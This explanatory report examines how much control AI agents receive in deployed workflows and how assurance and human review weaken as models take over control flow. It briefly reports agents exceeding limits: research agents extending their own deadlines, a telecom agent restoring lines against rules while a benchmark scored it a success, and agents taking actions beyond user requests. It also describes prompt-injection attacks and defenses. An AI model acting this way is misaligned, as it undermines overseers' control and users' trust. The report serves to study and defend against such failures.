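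The survey can't show that fixed workflows are safer. Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and the study doesn't compare failure rates between fixed workflows and open loops. The popularity of fixed sequences shows that teams trust them, but that may be because they are familiar or easy to explain to a manager. When Lwin and Kumar compared the two designs on the same translation tasks, the results were nearly equal.

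When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems in their survey results, agents ran for more steps before a person stepped in. Teams may shorten runs before release, or systems with short runs may be more likely to be released.

### Gates in public workflow templates

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* examines workflow designs directly instead of relying on self-report. It covers 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool in which users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. For each template, software traced whether a model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, and what steps came in between.

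| What stands between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A branch, parser or other piece of workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Nothing that the software detected | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.2% |

The first row is less reassuring than it sounds, because a parser that only puts the model's reply into the right format counts as workflow logic. In the card-dispute workflow, such a parser would accept 400 as a valid amount even if the customer had written 4,000. Error handling is also limited. About 30% of the templates have some, but the software could link it to a model's output in only 684 (11%). Most of the linked error handling consists of simple settings, such as retrying or continuing despite an error.

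The 2.8% for human approval and the 74% in the survey by Pan and colleagues measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The survey question covered people who check outputs during development as well as in use. The template study counted only explicit approval steps before an action, so it would miss a person who reads a saved email draft before sending it. Many templates are tutorials or starting points, and a company might add an approval step before using one. What people build and share as templates therefore doesn't show how carefully businesses run them.

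### Decision points in a recommender system

Ao and colleagues, whose platform for Tencent's recommender systems found the mismatched item weight, call their design principle "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines". An operator types a request in a chat, and a model sorts it into one of six categories. Code then follows a fixed sequence to prepare the data, train the recommendation model and evaluate it.

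If training fails, a language model reads excerpts from the error logs, suggests a cause and proposes new settings. A card shows these to the operator, who can approve them, reject them or supply different settings. If the model's stated confidence is below 0.4, the card disables approval, and the operator has to write the settings by hand.

Ao and colleagues kept a person at this point for two reasons. Some of the model's diagnoses made technical sense but broke business rules it had no access to, and operators knew things nobody had written down, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. A fixed workflow would have missed these facts too, because they were in neither the code nor the prompt. The cards also record who approved which change and when, which the company needs if a change later causes an incident.

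The evidence that this works is limited. The platform ran for 78 days across three lines of business and made 1,624 tool calls, of which 78.6% succeeded. But the approval cards had only an eight-day trial, with 16 runs from two test accounts. Nine runs finished, and one stalled because nobody answered the card. The trial can't show how often real operators would catch a bad proposal. Ao and colleagues also say, from memory, that setting up a new line of business now takes about three days instead of 14.

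The company in *Building an internal agent* reaches a similar mixture from the opposite direction, by starting with the model in control.

### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data from after the survey. It measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

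The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and better software contributed, along with more capable models. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. Part of its evidence is an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but few companies would accept that rate for unattended work.

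New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the OCC's terms, they have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 incidents with deployed agents, describes practitioners as often having to choose between approving every step and seeing only the final result. Watching and interrupting falls between these options, but it requires someone who is present and understands the work.

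Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average is close to the ten-step mark in the survey by Pan and colleagues, although here the model picks the actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. These figures exclude sessions that run without a user, which probably include the longest unattended runs.

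OpenAI's data show that people are delegating larger tasks to Codex, its coding agent (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, 2026). The share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026, reaching 25.6% according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A model estimated the task lengths from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data. The estimates are of human working time, and an agent may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

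Total running time can overstate how long individual agents run. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest 1% of users among its staff regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. This requires several agents running at once, so no single agent necessarily ran for long. Among users outside OpenAI, about two thirds never ran two sessions at the same time, according to *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, a summary of the Codex study.

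Individual projects provide better evidence of long unattended runs:

- Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes agents that built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours overnight.
- *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five research agents that each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft, without research advice or requests for permission.
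- *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system that ran machine-learning experiments for over 30 days, with a person giving directions every three to five days.

These long runs were still structured. Blahunka's agents took every feature through the same stages of planning, building, review and correction, and another agent managed them. *Deep Researcher Agent* required a short trial of every experiment, which stopped 18% of experiments before they wasted computing time. The research agents received only standard messages, such as an instruction to resume after a usage limit, but three of the five mistook an old message for a new one and extended their own deadlines by up to 260 seconds. All three accounts come from people who built or ran the systems, so they show that long runs are possible but don't show that they are typical.

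### Software, insurance and the speed of feedback

Autonomy has clearly grown since 2025 in software engineering, and individual projects suggest the same for machine-learning research. The evidence is much weaker in other fields. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew fastest outside software development, but this doesn't show that agents there run unattended for longer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic's business customers made through its API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

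Anthropic also had Claude rate how independently agents were acting in a sample of these calls, on a scale from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2, while calls that monitored email for urgent messages averaged 7.5. The ratings are a model's estimates from limited context, but they are consistent with tighter control in health work.

Pan and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to how quickly mistakes show up. A coding agent can compile its program and run the tests within minutes, so it can retry after a failure without a person's help. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

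Suppose an AI agent prepares 50 insurance requests a day, and a model update makes it leave out a required document in 4% of them. If the insurer takes 30 days to reply, the agent will have prepared 1,500 requests, about 60 of them faulty, before the first refusal arrives. A nurse who checks every request would find about two faulty ones on the first day. A nurse who checks a random tenth would find the first after about five days on average. For this kind of work, human review catches errors early, as automated tests do for code.

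Slow feedback also makes it harder to give an agent more freedom later. A software team can rerun its tests after every model update, but teams in regulated fields often have no public data to test on. Pan and colleagues report that the insurance team spent months collecting and labelling its own data. The team also has a second model score each answer, sends the doubtful ones to experts, and has the experts check a random sample of the rest.

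Software engineering agents also have more or less autonomy depending on the harm a mistake could do. The agent that migrates Spark code can explore freely because a failed attempt affects only the sandbox. Another team's agent diagnoses failures in live computer systems, where a wrong command could make an outage worse. That agent can only read data and write reports, and engineers decide what to do.

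## What assurance is lost as the model takes over control flow

The team whose agent diagnoses failures in live systems has reason to believe that the agent won't make an outage worse. The claim is that the agent can't change a live system, and the argument is that it acts only through its tools, none of which can make changes. The evidence is the list of tools and a test in which the systems reject the agent's attempts to write to them. The claim, argument and evidence form an assurance case, which *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has certain properties in a particular context. If the team adds a tool that restarts servers, it will need a new argument that the agent won't make an outage worse.

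*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim, which differ in strength: exact claims, which hold on every run under stated assumptions; claims about a named set of test runs; and upper limits on the probability of a violation. In 456 recorded runs, a telecom support agent never broke a rule against making two tool calls in one message. But the runs covered only 114 tasks, four times each, so Huang counts 114 independent cases. That record is compatible with violations in up to 2.6% of runs.

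### Six stages of control

Each row of the table gives the model more to decide than the first row does, where it only writes text inside fixed steps.

| What the model does | Argument that stops working | What can replace it | How much weaker the replacement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in content | Comparing a step's output with one expected result | Repeated tests of that step | 300 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1%. Arguments about the order of steps still hold |
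| Picks among listed branches | Working out from the input which path a case will take | Tests of each choice on cases with known answers | Each choice has an error rate, but testers can still list the paths and prove what they have in common |
| Orders and repeats listed tools, up to a step limit | Listing the paths, meaningful branch coverage, proof of order, comparison with a prescribed path | A monitor on every call, and tests of whole runs | Exact for each prohibition in the monitor, statistical for everything else |
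| Writes a plan that code or a person approves before it runs | Using one set of path tests and proofs for all cases | A new check of every plan | Equally strong where code checks a written rule, much weaker where a person has to spot the problem |
| Plans and acts freely, with checks on single actions | Any review of the whole course of action before it starts | Narrow permissions, reversible actions, monitoring and audits of samples | Limits the damage from foreseen mistakes, but harmful combinations of permitted actions can get through |
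| Creates new tools or sub-agents | Tests and permissions tied to a fixed list of tools | A sandbox, restricted accounts and a spending cap | Limits what the system can reach, and establishes little about what it does there |

*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a system at the first stage. Two runs on the same code follow the same steps and differ only in the model's output.

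The biggest loss of assurance comes when the model can repeat its choices, as with the dispute agent's 72 million possible sequences. The number of sequences can be this large even when the model has very few actions to choose from. In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026), a model operating a microscope chooses only whether to take a measurement, make a scan or stop, but 25 such decisions allow about 67 million sequences.

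Assurance doesn't fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. A written plan restores some of the assurance arguments that are lost with a step-limited loop, because a program can examine the plan before any of it is carried out.

### Card disputes at three stages

Suppose the bank wants to assert that, in its dispute process, no claim over 1,000 settles without a manager's review and every customer gets a written confirmation after settlement.

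When the model only fills in the form, both claims follow from the code, because every path for a large amount includes the review and every path ends with settlement and a letter.

At the plan stage, the model reads the customer's letter and writes a list of steps. A program checks that a review precedes any large settlement and that a confirmation follows it. Both claims are then as firm as in the fixed version, as long as the system runs only the approved plan and completes it. But if the transaction lookup shows that a joint account holder has already received the refund, the plan may not cover this, and the model then has to write a new plan.

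When the agent chooses the order of its tool calls, a monitor can still guarantee the review but not the letter because, as Huang points out, refusing calls cannot make an action happen. The simplest remedy is to have code send the letter whenever a settlement succeeds, which takes that step out of the model's control.

Adding a monitor also creates a different system that needs its own tests. In 32 of Huang's telecom runs, the contract for a phone line had ended, and in 30 of those the agent broke the rules by restoring the line. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes. A monitor would have blocked all 30 restorations, but the recordings can't show what the agent would have done next.

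### An agent inside each step

In one common combination, code controls the order of the steps and an agent works freely within each one, as in the insurance team's system. The Canadian bank BMO is evaluating such a design in an internal pilot. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on five workflows, including 50 synthetic card disputes.

A model first drafts a graph of steps from the bank's policy, and people review it before anyone uses it. The dispute graph has 26 steps and nine decisions. At each step, the agent receives only the part of the policy and the tools that the step requires. It returns its findings in a set format. Code then checks them, stores what later steps need and selects the next step.

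The table gives the share of disputes that each version handled correctly in all three runs.

| Model | One agent with the whole policy | Agents inside fixed steps | Same steps, but the model picks the next one | Same steps, but each gets the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 96% | 84% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 90% | 34% | 16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 24% | 70% | Not tested | Not tested |

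Fixed control flow helped on these disputes, but shorter instructions helped more. An open agent loop could also receive its instructions in parts, so not all of the gain over a single agent is evidence for fixed steps. Which change matters more depends on the task. On a telecom benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 47.5 points when it picked the next step and 22.5 when every step had the whole policy. The test also put model control at a disadvantage, because the model could jump to any step in the graph, including ones that made no sense at that point.

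The clearest advantage of fixed steps was in following the procedure. On the longest disputes, 70–91% of runs with fixed steps completed all the required operations in the right order. The single agent never did, although it reached the right outcome without attempting a forbidden action in 72–77% of runs.

The cost per dispute rose to about four times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and six times as much with Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell with Amazon Nova 2 Lite. Schabert and Peters also found that delivering a procedure in steps more than doubled the cost.

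This design guarantees that the agent follows a permitted sequence with permitted tools. It doesn't guarantee good judgement within a step, and it can't handle a case that needs a sequence the graph doesn't include. In the gym claim, an agent that checks evidence might detect the death certificate, but it can act on this only if the format has a place to report it and the graph has a branch for it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in the graph would make the system enforce the wrong procedure every time. They used inexpensive models and didn't measure the work of writing and updating the graphs.

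### A plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

Fixing the plan early also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. If the model writes a complete program from the user's request before reading any pages or emails, their contents can fill in values or select an existing branch, but they can't add a step.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a web agent called Baya that works this way, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that had access to the sites' programming interfaces but chose its steps as it went. In a separate security test, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the other agent. Baya took almost four times as long per task, and the researchers had to write a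 documented list of operations for each website by hand. An earlier analysis of the original benchmark had found no tasks whose steps depended on the content of the pages.

The results are very different when the content an agent reads determines its steps. *Trident* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to an email, file or web page. In one, the user asks the agent to deal with whatever a caterer's email requests. CaMeL, an earlier system that also writes its program first, completed only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. No attack on it succeeded, while 68.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent with the same model. Planning early was one reason for the low completion rate. Another was a separate rule about data, which blocked a harmless call in 574 runs because the call depended on untrusted content.

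A fixed plan guarantees that hidden text can't introduce new operations. It doesn't guarantee a good result, since a dishonest seller could still trick the agent into buying a counterfeit instead of the real product the user asked for. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner that had to find the price of a New Year's gift but couldn't see the payment descriptions. Its answer was correct but ungrounded, because it guessed that the only payment on 1 January was for the gift.

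In card disputes, the customer's letter is itself untrusted. If the bank fixed the plan before any model read the letter, every claim would start with the same program, and the bank would again have a fixed workflow. If the model reads the letter first, as in the plan version above, a dishonest customer can influence the plan, and the bank depends on the plan check.

*Trident* proposes a compromise in which one model plans without seeing untrusted text and sends a second model questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no. The system counts the bits of information in the answers and in signals such as refused calls. If these carry b bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, so ten yes/no answers allow 1,024. Typical runs used roughly 24 to 36 bits, which allows at least 17 million, so the limit alone gives little protection. The system completed 54–74%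 of runs under attack, but only 22–41% of those in which the untrusted text determined which actions to take. When a simulated user approved every request, 3.4–4.8% of attacks succeeded, and none did when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

### How well people catch bad actions

Real reviewers are far less reliable than that ideal user. Four studies from 2026 measured how many bad actions or faulty results people catch:

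- Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who did coding work with an agent. One approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command.
- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many looked harmless alone, such as sending an approved auditor a file that contained data the user had said not to share.
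- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request.
- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people check an agent's code. Some of it passed the visible tests but contained a hidden defect.

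| Study and type of review | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary approval prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, checking finished code | 39% (and fixed) |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary approval prompts | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, a summary of the action's consequences | 76% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. People probably look harder when half the requests are unsafe than when one dangerous command appears among many routine ones, which is closer to normal use. Some of Yan's extra actions were also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always a mistake. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

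In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a full log of earlier steps reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 32.5%, and a summary of the consequences reduced them to 24.2%, although the difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. People took about 33 seconds to judge the summary, twice as long as an ordinary prompt. If the dispute agent asked for approval four times per claim, reviewing a day's 1,200 claims at that speed would take 44 hours.

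People also tend to stop paying close attention after approving many requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some users turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

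Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect in 400 people who reviewed agents' code over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the increase. But Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that attention fades quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between, though those 11 tasks involved just six people. People were highly confident in 79% of the cases where they left a defect in place.

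Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, is weaker among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks from their own field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked people to identify aircraft and found the bias in 9.0% of responses from the general public and 3.9% of those from West Point, the US military academy. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, was much more common, at about 45% in both groups. An experienced dispute manager may therefore do better than the volunteers in these studies, but may also reject sound proposals.

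Approving a plan might work better than approving single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. The higher rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

If approval is part of an assurance case, the bank needs evidence that it works, because an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than the bank's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals, and planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. The planted proposals need to be clearly wrong, because people often disagree about borderline cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who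 judged whether 125 agent actions were risky reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Whether control flow should stay in code

Luo and colleagues want the model to interpret each case while "code owns control". The argument for this design where failure would do serious harm is that bad judgement within one step can do only limited damage, and engineers can prove the rest correct. Opponents expect capable models to handle unforeseen cases better than any path written in advance, so that rigid paths become the larger risk. They can point to software repair, where agents have overtaken a fixed pipeline that used to beat them, and to CaMeL's low completion rate on tasks where the steps depend on content read along the way.

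The evidence on whether better models close the gap is mixed. On BMO's disputes, letting the model pick the next step lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 56 points but the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna's by only 12. On the telecom benchmark, both scores fell by about 50 points. Greater capability also doesn't ensure compliance. Claude Opus 5 broke a procedural rule in more than a third of its successful runs on behalf of patients.

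Advocates of fixed control flow need to show that it still performs better than model control with the strongest models, on cases the designers hadn't seen, after counting silent failures and the work of keeping the paths up to date. Advocates of model control need to show that agents recognise unforeseen cases and gain more on them than they lose on ordinary ones.

Whether an agent makes fewer errors than a fixed workflow depends partly on how many cases are unforeseen. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 claims are of kinds nobody foresaw. The fixed workflow gets all 100 wrong, plus 0.5% of the ordinary claims, for about 150 errors. The agent gets 20 of the 100 wrong, so it makes fewer errors overall if it fails on less than about 1.3% of ordinary claims. Showing that would take about 230 test runs without a failure. If only 10 claims are unforeseen and the agent gets two of them wrong, it must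 fail on less than about 0.6% of ordinary claims, which would take over 500 runs without a failure to show. The limits would be stricter if the agent's errors cost more than the workflow's, which is likely if it has more tools.

The bank could also divide the work. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes letting agents explore new problems, then turning the paths that prove reliable into ordinary code that runs without a model. Common claims would then get the stronger assurance of fixed code, and agents would handle the rest. But something still has to decide which claims are common, and it could mistake a charge to a dead woman's card for an ordinary one.
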